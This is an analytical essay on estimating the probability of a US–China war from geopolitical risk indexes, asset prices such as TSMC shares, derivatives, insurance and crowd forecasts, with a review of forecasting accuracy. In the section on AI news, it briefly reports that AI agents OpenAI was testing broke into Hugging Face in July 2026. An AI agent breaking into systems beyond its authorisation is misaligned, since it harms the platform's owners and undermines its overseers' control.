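Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, built the best-known index of geopolitical risk by searching newspaper archives for articles that combine geopolitical terms with terms for risk. The main version covers ten newspapers since 1985, and a historical version covers three since 1900. The index is scaled so that its average for 1985–2019 is 100. They also publish indexes for 44 countries, which count only articles that name the country or its major cities. These country indexes reflect an American perspective on each country's risks.

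The index was checked against history and economic data. It spikes around the two world wars, at the start of the Korean War, during the Cuban Missile Crisis and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. High readings tend to come before falls in investment, share prices and employment.

The index is much less useful as a warning. According to *Geopolitical Risk Indices* (2026), a compilation of market data, the index, which measures newspaper coverage of geopolitical risk, fell from 168 in January 2026 to 117 in February. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began around the end of February, and the daily index stood at 369 on 1 March.

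Keyword searches also pick up irrelevant articles. To reduce this problem, *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) uses a language model to score the intensity of geopolitical risk in about five million articles published since 1960, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also provides separate series for pairs of countries, which distinguish the country that starts a confrontation from the one that responds.

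*US–China Tensions* (Rogers, Sun and Webster, 2021) introduced an index for the United States and China alone. The index peaked at the start of the pandemic in 2020, higher than during the 2018–19 trade disputes. Sun reports that a later version also rose around the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999, the mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001 and the war in Ukraine. To validate that version, *U.S.-China Tension* (Rogers, Sun and Sun, 2024) showed that it moves with US companies' statements about their business, anti-China bills in Congress and disagreements between the two countries at the United Nations.

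These checks suggest that the index measures hostility well, but the risk of war doesn't always rise and fall with hostility. In April 2001, a Chinese pilot had died and China was holding the crew of an American military aircraft. That situation was probably closer to a war than early 2020, when the two governments were blaming each other for the spread of a virus.

A reading of 200 on the geopolitical risk index means that twice the usual share of articles matched the search. To turn that into a probability, an economist would need to know how often great powers went to war after similar readings, but there have been too few such wars since 1900 to tell. Many of the spikes also came from events other than wars between great powers. METI, Japan's economy ministry, links the highest readings since 2000 to the 2001 attacks, the Iraq War, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Iran war.

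Indexes that use other data have the same limitation. SUERF's *Assessing structural geopolitical risk* describes one that combines each country's characteristics with those of other countries, weighted by geographical and ideological distance. By 2025 it had reached levels comparable to those of the late Cold War, which ended without a war between the superpowers.

### From a price to a probability

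Suppose that a share would be worth V_peace if investors were certain there would be no war, and V_war if they were certain there would be one. If they care only about the average outcome and think war has probability p, they will pay

price = p × V_war + (1 − p) × V_peace.

Solving for p gives

p = (V_peace − price) / (V_peace − V_war).

In an invented example, a share would be worth $100 in peace and 70% less, or $30, in war. If it trades at $90, the implied probability of war is 10/70, or about 14%.

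The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the peace value, because the share never trades in a world where war is impossible. The table varies the peace value while keeping the price at $90 and the war value at $30.

| Assumed peace value | Implied probability of war |
|---|---|
| $90 | 0% |
| $95 | 8% |
| $100 | 14% |
| $105 | 20% |
| $110 | 25% |

Two analysts whose peace values differ by only 10% could therefore report probabilities of 8% and 20%. The probability also depends on the assumed loss. With a peace value of $100, it is 20% if a war would halve the share's value and 10% if a war would reduce it to zero.

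Changes in the price are easier to interpret than its level. If the share drops from $90 to $88 within an hour of alarming news about Taiwan, its peace value has probably stayed the same, so the implied probability of war has risen by about three percentage points (2/70). This method can show that investors became more worried, but not how worried they were to begin with.

The formula also doesn't show when investors expect a war. A share is a claim on profits far into the future, so its price reflects the risk of war over many years. If investors thought the whole 14% risk was spread evenly over the next ten years, the risk would be about 1.5% a year.

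Even with the right peace value, the formula would probably overstate the risk, because investors want extra compensation for assets that collapse in a war. They would be poorer then, so each dollar would matter more to them. If a dollar is worth m times as much to investors in war as in peace, and the price implies a probability q, the probability they actually believe is

p = q / (q + m(1 − q)).

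If m is 2, an implied probability of 14% falls to just under 8%.

An economic model of government bonds provides a rough estimate of m. *Disaster Risk through Investors' Eyes* (Margalef, 2024) assumes that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −4. Consumption falls by 29% in the model's severe economic disaster, which makes m about 3.9 (0.71^−4), but by only 2% in its typical war between states, which makes m about 1.1. The implied 14% would therefore mean that investors believe the probability is about 4% if the event is like the severe disaster, and about 13% if it is like the typical war. For most investors, a war between the United States and China would probably be closer to the severe disaster.

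Some evidence suggests that investors demand this compensation. *War Discourse and Disaster Premia* (Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong) analysed seven million *New York Times* articles from 160 years and found that US shares earned higher returns after periods with more coverage of war. The higher returns could be a reward for bearing the risk, or investors may have been too frightened. Either way, prices at those times would have implied too high a probability of war. The effect is small, though, as coverage of war predicted only about 1.35% of the variation in returns.

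### What TSMC's share price implies

The obvious company to use is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made about 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2023, according to Fortune (2023). An invasion or blockade could stop its exports, and even factories captured intact might not keep running without foreign equipment and materials.

Some analysts publish valuations that could serve as a peace value. The main valuation in Morningstar's *TSMC Sinks As Taiwan Strait Tensions Escalate*, for example, assumes no military attack on Taiwan. But valuations of TSMC differ far too much to give a useful probability. Simply Wall St, a share-analysis service, compared a share price of $365.90 with several of them. The table applies the formula to each, again assuming a war would destroy 70% of the peace value.

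| Stand-in for the peace value | Value | Implied probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| Highest analyst target | $525.39 | 43% |
| Main analyst target | $435.73 | 23% |
| Lowest analyst target | $326.50 | −17% |
| Simply Wall St's own estimate | About $282 | −43% |

A negative probability is impossible, so at least the last two values can't be what investors would pay if they were certain of peace. The analyst targets are also imperfect stand-ins, because they usually predict the price a year ahead and may already allow for some risk of war.

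An analyst could also estimate the peace value from similar companies. If they trade at 25 times their annual profits and TSMC trades at 20 times, the analyst might attribute the gap to Taiwan. However, a war would also hurt TSMC's largest customers. Continuum Economics, a research firm, reported in January 2026 that large US technology companies get 45% of their advanced chips directly from Taiwan. Suppose a war has a 14% chance and would cost TSMC 70% of its value and the comparison companies 40%. The war risk would then make TSMC only about 4.5% cheaper relative to the others. An analyst who assumed that the comparison companies' prices reflected no war risk would calculate a probability of about 6%, less than half the true figure.

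These difficulties help explain why TSMC's shares were at a record high in February 2026 even though Polymarket's traders gave an invasion of Taiwan that year a chance of about 10%. State Street's *Why various market risk metrics tell different stories* (2026) describes a similar disconnect across developed markets, which have often seemed calmer than the news would suggest.

A record price doesn't mean that investors see little risk of war, because the peace value may have risen too. Suppose TSMC's peace value is $100 a share and investors see a 5% risk of a war that would destroy 70% of it. They would pay $96.50. If demand for AI chips then raises the peace value to $150 while the risk they see doubles to 10%, they would pay $139.50, or 45% more.

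The two prices may still disagree somewhat. Crowd forecasts and corrected market prices suggest an annual invasion risk of 3% to 6.5%, which adds up to a 26% to 49% chance over ten years. If an invasion would wipe out 70% of TSMC's value, its shares should trade roughly 18% to 34% below their peace value. A discount of that size could easily go unnoticed, since analyst targets alone range from $326.50 to $525.39. But TSMC's investors may also see a lower risk than Polymarket's traders do, or expect the company to lose less than 70% of its value.

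Individual investors' decisions don't settle how likely a war is. Warren Buffett's company sold its $5 billion stake in TSMC within months of buying it, and he said in 2023 that he did not like TSMC's location. O'Malley and Mahncke point out in *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSM) Intrinsic Value* that the shares have since more than doubled. The sale was expensive, but a few years of peace do not show that Buffett was wrong about the risk.

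Also, the share price measures the risk to TSMC rather than the risk of great-power war. If the implied 14% were entirely the risk of an invasion, the chance of a US–China war starting this way would be about 5.6%, under the same assumptions about the American response as those used for the crowd forecasts.

### Currency options, default swaps and insurance

Options on the Taiwan dollar would avoid the problem of the peace value. Suppose a one-year option to buy a US dollar for 40 Taiwan dollars costs 0.02 Taiwan dollars more than an option to buy it for 41. If the US dollar ends the year above 41, the first option pays one Taiwan dollar more than the second. The price difference therefore implies about a 2% chance that the Taiwan dollar falls that far. If a war would almost certainly cause such a fall, the implied probability of war would be at most about 2%.

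That reasoning fails if traders expect the options not to pay out in a war. *No place to hide from any China-Taiwan conflict, investors say* (Reuters, 2025) reports that investors feared a Chinese takeover could end Taiwan's existence as a market with its own currency. Many wanted to prepare for an invasion but could not find a way. An option would be cheap, whatever the risk of war, if buyers thought the bank that sold it would be unable or forbidden to pay.

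Sovereign default swaps insure investors against a government's failure to repay its debt. Their annual cost is roughly the probability of default multiplied by the share of the debt investors would lose. Margalef's model uses data on 95 wars between states, which led to 45 defaults, and assumes that investors lose 56% of the debt when a government defaults. If the chance of default in a war is rounded to one half, the expected loss from a war is 28% of the debt. If insurance against a country's default cost 0.5% a year and war were the only possible cause, the implied annual risk of war would be about 1.8%.

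Default swaps might also help separate the fear of war from the fear of a trade dispute. In *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk*, Ortiz, Rodrigo and Saborido (2026) studied data from 42 economies between 2018 and 2025. They found that geopolitical shocks affected swap prices directly through the risk of default, while geoeconomic shocks affected them through expected interest rates and global financial conditions.

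Taiwan's government has almost no foreign debt to insure. China's government does borrow abroad, but its bonds may not react much to the danger that China will invade Taiwan. *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 300,000 monthly bond prices since 1822 and found that military threats lowered the bond prices of threatened states but not those of the states making the threats.

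It is unclear whether a war would raise or lower the price of American government bonds. In Margalef's simulation, a severe economic disaster raises their price because people want to save, while a typical war lowers it. Almost a month into the Iran war, *Bond yields surge as Iran war stirs inflation fears* (Mealha, 2026) reported that bond prices had fallen in both Europe and the United States because higher oil and gas costs had made investors expect more inflation. A US–China war could cause both a slump and inflation.

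Insurance premiums are more directly connected to war. If a one-year policy on a Taiwanese factory costs 2% of its value and a war would destroy half of that value, the premium would cover the expected losses as long as the chance of war that year was no more than 4%. The insurer's actual estimate must be lower, because the premium also pays for the insurer's costs and profit.

Shipping insurance premiums are limited evidence about the risk of great-power war. Standard London policies against war damage end automatically if war breaks out between any of Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China. Insurers can also cancel cover at a few days' notice, so they don't have to charge for risks that are months away. Premiums for voyages to Taiwan are therefore better evidence about the near-term danger of an attack or a quarantine than about the danger of a US–China war.

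Financial analysts who publish probabilities mostly rely on judgment rather than calculating them from prices. In mid-2026, after China's coastguard began radioing ships to ask which Taiwanese port they were heading for, Continuum Economics raised its probability of a full quarantine in 2027–28 from 10–15% to 20%. It kept its probability of an invasion at 5–10% over the two years, or about 2.5–5% a year, which is close to the range from the crowd forecasts and corrected market prices.

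### Did investors foresee earlier wars?

In 1914 most investors did not foresee the war until shortly before it began. The historian Niall Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, examined prices in London, then the world's largest capital market. A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June, but *The Times* did not mention possible financial consequences until 22 July. Russian bonds yielded 4.13% every week from 5 June to 24 July, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

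Russian bonds had lost 8.8% of their value by the end of the year. If investors had expected a war to cause a loss of that size, a ten-percentage-point rise in the probability of war would have cut the price by about 0.9% and lifted the yield to 4.17%. The weekly figures show no such change. The Austrian yield did rise, from 4.65% on 10 July to 5.00% on 24 July, equivalent to a price fall of about 7%, but investors may have expected only a local war between Austria and Serbia.

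The major stock exchanges had closed by 31 July 1914, and London's did not reopen until January 1915. Financial prices can therefore be unavailable when people most want to know the risk of war.

It is hard to tell from bond prices whether investors in 1914 thought war was unlikely or thought it would do little damage. Either belief would keep a bond's price near its peace value, because the formula depends on both the probability of war and the loss. Ferguson stresses that investors were surprised, but he also notes that people in finance were especially prone to expect a short war. London bond prices had also become less sensitive to politics by then. *Political risk and the international bond market* (Ferguson 2006) found that political events moved them much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880.

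Investors anticipated the Second World War better than the First. German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to fall in 1935. Ferguson concludes that investors had learned from the previous war, although he suggests that such lessons fade after about 25 years. The Depression makes the evidence less clear, because many governments were defaulting for reasons unrelated to war. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes used the prospect of a European war as an example of something whose probability nobody could calculate.

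Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, extended the test to wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. He used government bond yields to estimate how likely contemporaries thought each war was, and found that investors tended to underestimate the risk. Margalef found the same for Ukraine. His model's estimated probability of disaster stayed low in the months before Russia's 2022 invasion and jumped once it began.

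*Pricing Conflict Risk* (Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera, 2023) disputes Chadefaux's interpretation. A fall in prices when war breaks out does not by itself show that investors had underestimated the risk. In the invented example, a share worth $90 drops to $30 when war starts, even if 14% was the correct probability the day before. To show a bias, researchers would also have to count the times when prices implied a 14% risk and no war followed.

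Rexer and colleagues studied 313 outbreaks of violence in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020, mostly in middle-income countries. When government forces were involved, bond prices were down by an average of 1.2 points after 15 days, on a scale where full repayment is 100. They estimate that investors initially priced in only 14% of the effect the conflict should have had, but about three-quarters after 15 days. These conflicts were much smaller than a great-power war, and many investors would presumably react faster to an attack on Taiwan. Still, prices reacted most in countries with no conflict in the previous ten years, where investors had the least reason to expect one, and Taiwan has been at peace for much longer than that.

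## How have the forecasts moved since 2022?

The Metaculus forecast of a US–China war before 2035 fell from 22% in late 2021 to 9% three years later, then rose to 15% by November 2025. The implied annual risk was about the same at the start and end of that period, at a little under 2%. Polymarket's price for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2026 more than halved in the first five months of that year, mostly because the deadline was approaching. Neither forecast visibly moved in response to AI news, although the readings are too far apart in time to rule out a modest effect.

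### The forecast of a US–China war

The question opened in October 2021, and Beck quoted its forecast in an essay apparently written that December. A commenter on *War between the US and China* gave a lower figure, probably in August 2022. The forecasts for December 2024 and November 2025 come from archived copies of the question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL. In between, two other Metaculus pages listed it as a similar question: *Will there be a China-Russia war by 2035?* by havlickova.blanka and *What will be the number of conflicts with critical impacts* by H559 (2021).

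| Date | Forecast | Forecasters | Years left | Implied annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 22% | Not stated | 13.1 | 1.9% |
| Probably August 2022 | 16% | Not stated | 12.4 | 1.4% |
| December 2024 | 9% | 433 | 10.0 | 0.9% |
| January 2025 | 10% | Not stated | 9.9 | 1.1% |
| October 2025 | 12% | 563 | 9.2 | 1.4% |
| November 2025 | 15% | 575 | 9.1 | 1.8% |

If the annual risk stays the same, a forecast with a fixed end date should fall over time, because each year without a war leaves less time for one. Had the annual risk stayed at its December 2024 level, the forecast would have fallen from 9% to about 8% by the following November. Allowing for that decline, the estimated risk rose by nearly seven percentage points rather than six.

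The shorter time remaining explains less than half of the earlier fall. If the annual risk implied in December 2021 had stayed constant, the forecast would have fallen from 22% to about 17% by December 2024, but it was 9%. The question was only about six weeks old when Beck quoted it, so the 22% may have come from a small number of forecasters.

The crowd also grew by 142 people, to 575, between December 2024 and November 2025. Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight, so the newest 142 forecasts carry about 96% of the total weight. The combined forecast could therefore have risen from 9% to 15% even if none of the original 433 people had changed their minds. Some of them probably did, but the two readings can't show how many.

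### Which years became more dangerous?

A second Metaculus question, *Will there be active warfare between the United States and China* (2020), helps show which years the forecasters became more worried about, because it covers the period before 2027. In December 2024, its forecast was 4%, while the forecast for the question about 2035 was 9%. These imply a 96% chance of peace until 2027 and a 91% chance until 2035, so the chance of a war from 2027 to 2034, assuming none before then, was 1 − 0.91/0.96, or about 5%. The table repeats the calculation for November 2025.

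| | December 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| War before 2027 | 4% | 2.5% |
| War before 2035 | 9% | 15% |
| Annual hazard until 2027 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Annual hazard from 2027 to 2034 | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The fall from 4% to 2.5% is almost exactly what the passage of time would produce. Nearly all of the increase in risk was for the years from 2027 onwards, and the hazard for those years more than doubled.

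This may have partly corrected a mistake. The December 2024 forecasts implied that the annual risk of war would drop by two-thirds at the start of 2027, which is hard to justify. The two questions had different groups of forecasters and somewhat different wording, so probably nobody had checked whether the forecasts were consistent. By November 2025 they were much more consistent.

Forecasts for two other wars did not rise. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a China–India war by 2035 a 15% chance and a US–Russia war before 2050 a 9% chance, according to the list of similar questions beside havlickova.blanka's. By the autumn, the China–India forecast had fallen to 12%, while the US–Russia forecast was still 9%. Users had apparently become more worried about a US–China war in particular, rather than about great-power war in general.

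However, a smaller crowd's forecast moved the other way. On Metaculus, the forecast chance of nuclear conflict between any of the US, China and Taiwan before 2035 fell from 4% in January 2025 to 1.5% in November. Over the same period, the forecast chance of a US–China war rose from 10% to 15%. Together, the forecasts imply that the chance that a US–China war would turn nuclear fell from at most 40% to at most 10%. No obvious event in 2025 would justify so large a change. Only 28 people had answered the nuclear question by November, so a few new forecasters could easily have caused the fall.

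The median forecast for Barnett (2020), *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, moved earlier for a reason that probably had little to do with the danger of a US–China war. It was 2045 when the commenter quoted it in about 2022, and July 2035 by the time the question resolved. The question apparently counted the ten states with the largest military budgets as great powers. It resolved to 21 April 2024, although no new war between great powers began then. This was probably because Ukraine had spent so much on fighting Russia that it entered the top ten in figures a Stockholm research institute published that week, which made the existing war count. Forecasters who expected this would have chosen earlier dates without becoming more worried about China.

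### The price of an invasion in 2026

Passing time affects contracts that end soon much more. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported in early January that Polymarket's traders saw a 13% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of the year. By 8 May the price was 7%, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026), and by early June it was 6%.

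The January price implies an annual hazard of about 13%. If that hazard had stayed the same, the price would have fallen to 7.8% by early June, because less than seven months remained. The passage of time therefore explains about five points of the seven-point fall. Corrected for a 4% return on money, the prices are 9.6% in January and 3.9% in June, and time still explains about two-thirds of the fall.

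The rest need not mean that traders changed their minds about China either. If they think China would need two months of visible preparations before it could invade, and no preparations are under way, only the time after the next two months carries any risk. That left nearly ten months in January but less than five in early June. With the same underlying risk, the price should have fallen from 13% to about 6.7%, close to the actual 6%.

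Forecasts that always look the same distance ahead avoid this problem. For example, the forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's six-month Taiwan question rose only from 0% in a 2024 round to 1% in December 2025.

An undated forecast is almost useless for tracking how forecasts have changed. Improve the News' *Metaculus* page, which collects public claims, lists a 10% chance that China will attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026, but doesn't give the date of the forecast. The implied annual hazard is 10% if the forecast dates from 1 January, but about 16% if it dates from late May.

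Small price movements are also weak evidence when a contract has few traders. Value The Markets' *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan* covered a contract on China invading Taiwan by 30 June 2026. The contract had a trading volume of only $495, and the article estimated that a $9,148 purchase would move its price by five points. The market for the end of 2026 was much deeper. In January, a new account spent about $37,000 on it at an average of 13.7 cents a share, so the purchase can hardly have moved the price. People debated online whether the buyer had inside information or was just taking a risk.

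None of these contracts shows how today's prices compare with opinion before 2022. The closest baseline comes from six anonymous superforecasters, whose estimates the online magazine UnHerd published, apparently in mid-2021. Their median estimate was a 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026, with individual estimates from 8% to 23%. That median implies about 3% a year, while recent crowd forecasts and corrected prices suggest 3% to 6.5% a year for an invasion alone. The estimated risk has probably risen since then, though the gap could also be due to the different group of forecasters.

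The same superforecasters put the chance that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid at 83%. In October 2024, the combined forecast of 1,260 people on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) was 65%. If opinion really fell by that much, the implied chance of a US–China war through an invasion fell by about a fifth, even with no change in the estimated risk of invasion.

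### Did political events move the forecasts?

Chinese military activity near Taiwan has grown far more than any of these forecasts. Chinese military planes now enter Taiwan's air defence zone more than 245 times a month, up from at most ten times a month five years ago, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. If forecasters had based their estimates on those counts, their figures for the annual risk of war would have risen steadily instead of falling and then recovering.

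The table compares the readings before and after the main events. The third column shows what the second reading would have been if the annual hazard had stayed the same.

| Events between the readings | Before | Expected from time alone | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *US–China war before 2035* | | | |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 22% (December 2021) | 21% | 16% (about August 2022) |
| US chip controls, balloon crisis, Biden–Xi summit, Lai's election | 16% (about August 2022) | 13% | 9% (December 2024) |
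| DeepSeek's market shock, tariff war | 10% (January 2025) | 9% | 12% (October 2025) |
| China–Japan dispute | 12% (October 2025) | 12% | 15% (November 2025) |
| *Invasion by end of 2026* | | | |
| Detention of General Zhang Youxia | 13% (early January 2026) | 12% | About 10% (February 2026) |
| Start of the Iran war | About 10% (February 2026) | 8% | 7% (8 May 2026) |
| Trump–Xi summit in Beijing | 7% (8 May 2026) | 6% | 6% (early June 2026) |
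| *Invasion by end of 2027* | | | |
| Renewed fighting in Iran, AI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 15.5% (mid-June 2026) | 14% | 13% (29 July 2026) |

The war in Ukraine did not produce a lasting rise in the forecast. Russia's difficulties may have made a Chinese attack seem less likely, or the new question may have attracted forecasters who were less worried. The reading of 16% could date from just before or just after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in early August 2022.

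The next interval lasts more than two years. In that time, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon (February 2023), Biden and Xi held a summit (November 2023), and Taiwan elected Lai Ching-te president (January 2024). Presumably the balloon incident and the election increased tensions and the summit reduced them, but two readings aren't enough to separate their effects.

The China–Japan dispute matches the timing of the rise in the war forecast better than any other event in the table. On 7 November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could justify military action. The forecast rose by three points in about three weeks. The news stories beside the question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL included one about a Chinese threat to a US ally.

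The dispute may not have caused the rise. A crisis should raise the immediate danger most, yet the forecast of active warfare before 2027 fell from 3% to 2.5% over the same weeks. Twelve more people also joined the crowd of forecasters, and the newest 12 forecasts carry more than a fifth of the weight. The dates are uncertain too, since one archived copy of the question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL is dated 3 November but shows a news story from 18 November.

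In 2026, the clearest fall beyond what the passage of time would explain followed the detention on 24 January of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general caught up in the purge of Chinese commanders. The price was about 10% at some point in February, compared with the 12% expected from the passage of time alone. Losing experienced commanders is a plausible reason to expect a delay, but a gap of one or two points is within such a market's normal noise.

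The evidence on the Iran war is slightly better. In January, some traders argued that American involvement in Venezuela gave China an opportunity to invade Taiwan. The much larger war in Iran should have given it a better one, but in May the price of the contract for an invasion by the end of 2026 was no higher than expected given the time left. TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) reports that oil prices fell by more than 5% in a day in mid-June as hopes of peace grew, while the price of the contract for an invasion by the end of 2027 did not change that day or that week. If traders had thought the war was encouraging China, the prospect of peace should have lowered that price, although it may have stayed the same because few people were trading.

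The June agreement to pause the fighting had collapsed by early July, as Frances recounts in *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%*. The invasion price then fell, though trading was thin. US officials think a distant American war might not encourage Beijing because China may have concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion would have to succeed quickly, according to OBOZ.UA's *У США оцінили, чи піде Китай на вторгнення на Тайвань* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report.

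The May summit had no visible effect on the price. A copy of Polymarket's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* still showed 7% on 14 May, and the early June price was what would be expected from the passage of time alone. Because these prices are whole percentages, a change of about one point in the annual hazard could go unseen.

For several other events, the series doesn't include prices from both before and after. The January price of 13% came after both the December 2025 drills around Taiwan and the American capture of Venezuela's president, and the series has no price from just before them. It also ends before the September 2026 summit. Frances (2026) reported a price of 2–3% two days before the summit, but for a contract on whether Trump would explicitly endorse Beijing's claim to Taiwan. Such a statement could make an invasion more likely or a US–China war less likely, so the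 contract's price can't be used to estimate the probability of either.

### Did AI news move them?

The effects of AI events on the forecast are also hard to isolate. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Many analysts saw this as the start of open competition over AI, and some feared it would make war more likely. The war forecast was lower by December 2024, but the balloon crisis, a summit and an election all came in between. The chip controls could have raised the forecast for a year without the rise showing up in the series.

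DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an AI model on 20 January 2025 that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. US technology shares dropped sharply a week later. The January forecast of 10% is from 23 January, between the release and the drop, and the next one, 12%, is from nine months later. By then the US and Chinese governments had imposed tariffs of over 100% on each other's goods and partly withdrawn them. Forecasts for other pairs of countries did not rise similarly, which suggests a cause specific to the United States and China, but the tariff war fits that description at least as well as AI.

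In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The market price of an invasion by the end of 2027 was lower at the end of that month than in mid-June. There was little reason to expect a rise, since the incident involved American companies and no Chinese target. No reading in the series is recent enough to reflect the US–China dialogue on AI that followed the September summit. Around 1 October, US officials reportedly said they considered an invasion in 2027 unlikely, and none of their reported reasons concerned AI.

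Even a serious reassessment of AI's effect on the risk of war would be hard to detect in these forecasts. Suppose that news about AI had convinced everyone on Metaculus in November 2025 that, in five of the remaining nine years, the risk of war was 20% higher than they had thought. Their forecast of a US–China war before 2035 would have risen only from 15% to about 16.5%, half as much as it had moved without explanation in the previous three weeks.

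The increase in 2025 is compatible with an AI effect, because it was concentrated in the forecasts for 2027 to 2034, when many people expect AGI. But those years also include two Taiwanese presidential elections and the period after China's military readiness target. Forecasters worried about either would have raised their forecasts for the same years.

Daily readings would allow a better test. An analyst could compare the change in the week after DeepSeek's release with ordinary weekly changes, and with the China–India forecast over the same days. This could reveal a sudden reaction but not a gradual one, because a steady rise much like the one that occurred could come from forecasters slowly taking AI more seriously during 2025 or slowly losing confidence in relations between Trump and Xi.

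## How accurate have forecasts of war been?

Forecasters have a good record on political questions that resolve within about a year, and many predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine several weeks ahead. They did much worse at forecasting how that war would go. Great-power wars are too rare for anyone to tell from a track record whether the annual risk is closer to 1% or 2%.

### Tournaments and long-range studies

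From 1987 to 2003, Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project asked experts for the probabilities of political events, mostly one to five years ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that many of the experts did worse than chance and all did worse than simple algorithms. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, deny that the experts' forecasts were no better than random guesses, but write that the experts struggled to beat people from other fields and past averages.

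The best forecasters in that project drew on many small pieces of knowledge and doubted their own ability to predict, while the worst applied one big idea to everything. Someone who derives the chance of a US–China war entirely from a theory about rising powers would be forecasting like the worst group.

The evidence for skilled forecasting comes mainly from a later tournament, which a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group competed. The tournament had 500 questions and drew more than a million forecasts, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, combined their forecasts and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. It beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Kokotajlo takes this to mean that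 its Brier scores were lower by those percentages.

The project also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25–30%. The comparison was between a market price and a statistical combination of the volunteers' forecasts, so some of the margin may come from how the forecasts were combined rather than from what the volunteers knew.

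Luck alone can't explain the best forecasters' results. About 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of volunteers each year, kept that status the next year. They were also more accurate 300 days before a question resolved than ordinary forecasters were 100 days before.

But almost all the questions resolved in less than a year, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A question about a US–China war within a year would not have qualified, since the forecasts on Metaculus imply a risk of only about 2%.

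Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasts over much longer periods. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that various borders would change. The event asked about happened within 25 years for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions.

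Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the other forecasters on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On the border questions, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups still beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change.

Expertise added nothing on the border questions, which matter more here because several of the border changes came about by force, including those between Russia and both Georgia and Ukraine. The study was also small, and its authors acknowledge that they deliberately chose questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success.

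### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists the site's earlier forecasts that Russia would invade that year, and Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* adds forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold. Clay Graubard, who runs a forecasting website, gave his estimate in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022). The last column of the table shows the score for each forecast.

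| Date | Forecaster | Probability of an invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | Metaculus | 35% | 0.42 |
| About 1 January 2022 | Clay Graubard | 62% | 0.14 |
| 18 January | Metaculus | 52% | 0.23 |
| 31 January | Metaculus, from Astral Codex Ten | 44% | 0.31 |
| 12 February | Metaculus | 65% | 0.12 |
| 14 February | Manifold, from Astral Codex Ten | 36% | 0.41 |
| 22 February | Metaculus | 89% | 0.01 |

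Five weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus users considered it more likely than not. Their forecast then fell for a while, and Graubard also lowered his estimate in January, while Russia and the United States were holding talks. Whether the crowd was right therefore depends on the date chosen. A Brier score of 0.42 is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets for always answering 50%, while 0.01 is nearly perfect.

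The method of combining forecasts mattered too. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* reported that at one point before the invasion, Metaculus' own weighted prediction was 65% while the median user's was 79%. The 65% in the table may be the weighted figure, in which case it understates what the typical user believed.

Metaculus also seemed to do better than the superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten, although the questions had different wordings and deadlines. One superforecaster, Robert de Neufville, told 80,000 Hours that when a colleague asked him about an invasion in January, his answer was basically "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He later called this mirror imaging, the assumption that other people see a situation as you do. He changed his mind in February, partly because Russia was taking steps needed only for a real invasion, such as moving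 blood supplies.

Good Judgment Open lists a final crowd forecast of 100% for an invasion, from 377 forecasters. This shouldn't be treated as evidence of their accuracy, because the last forecasts on a question may have been made after the event.

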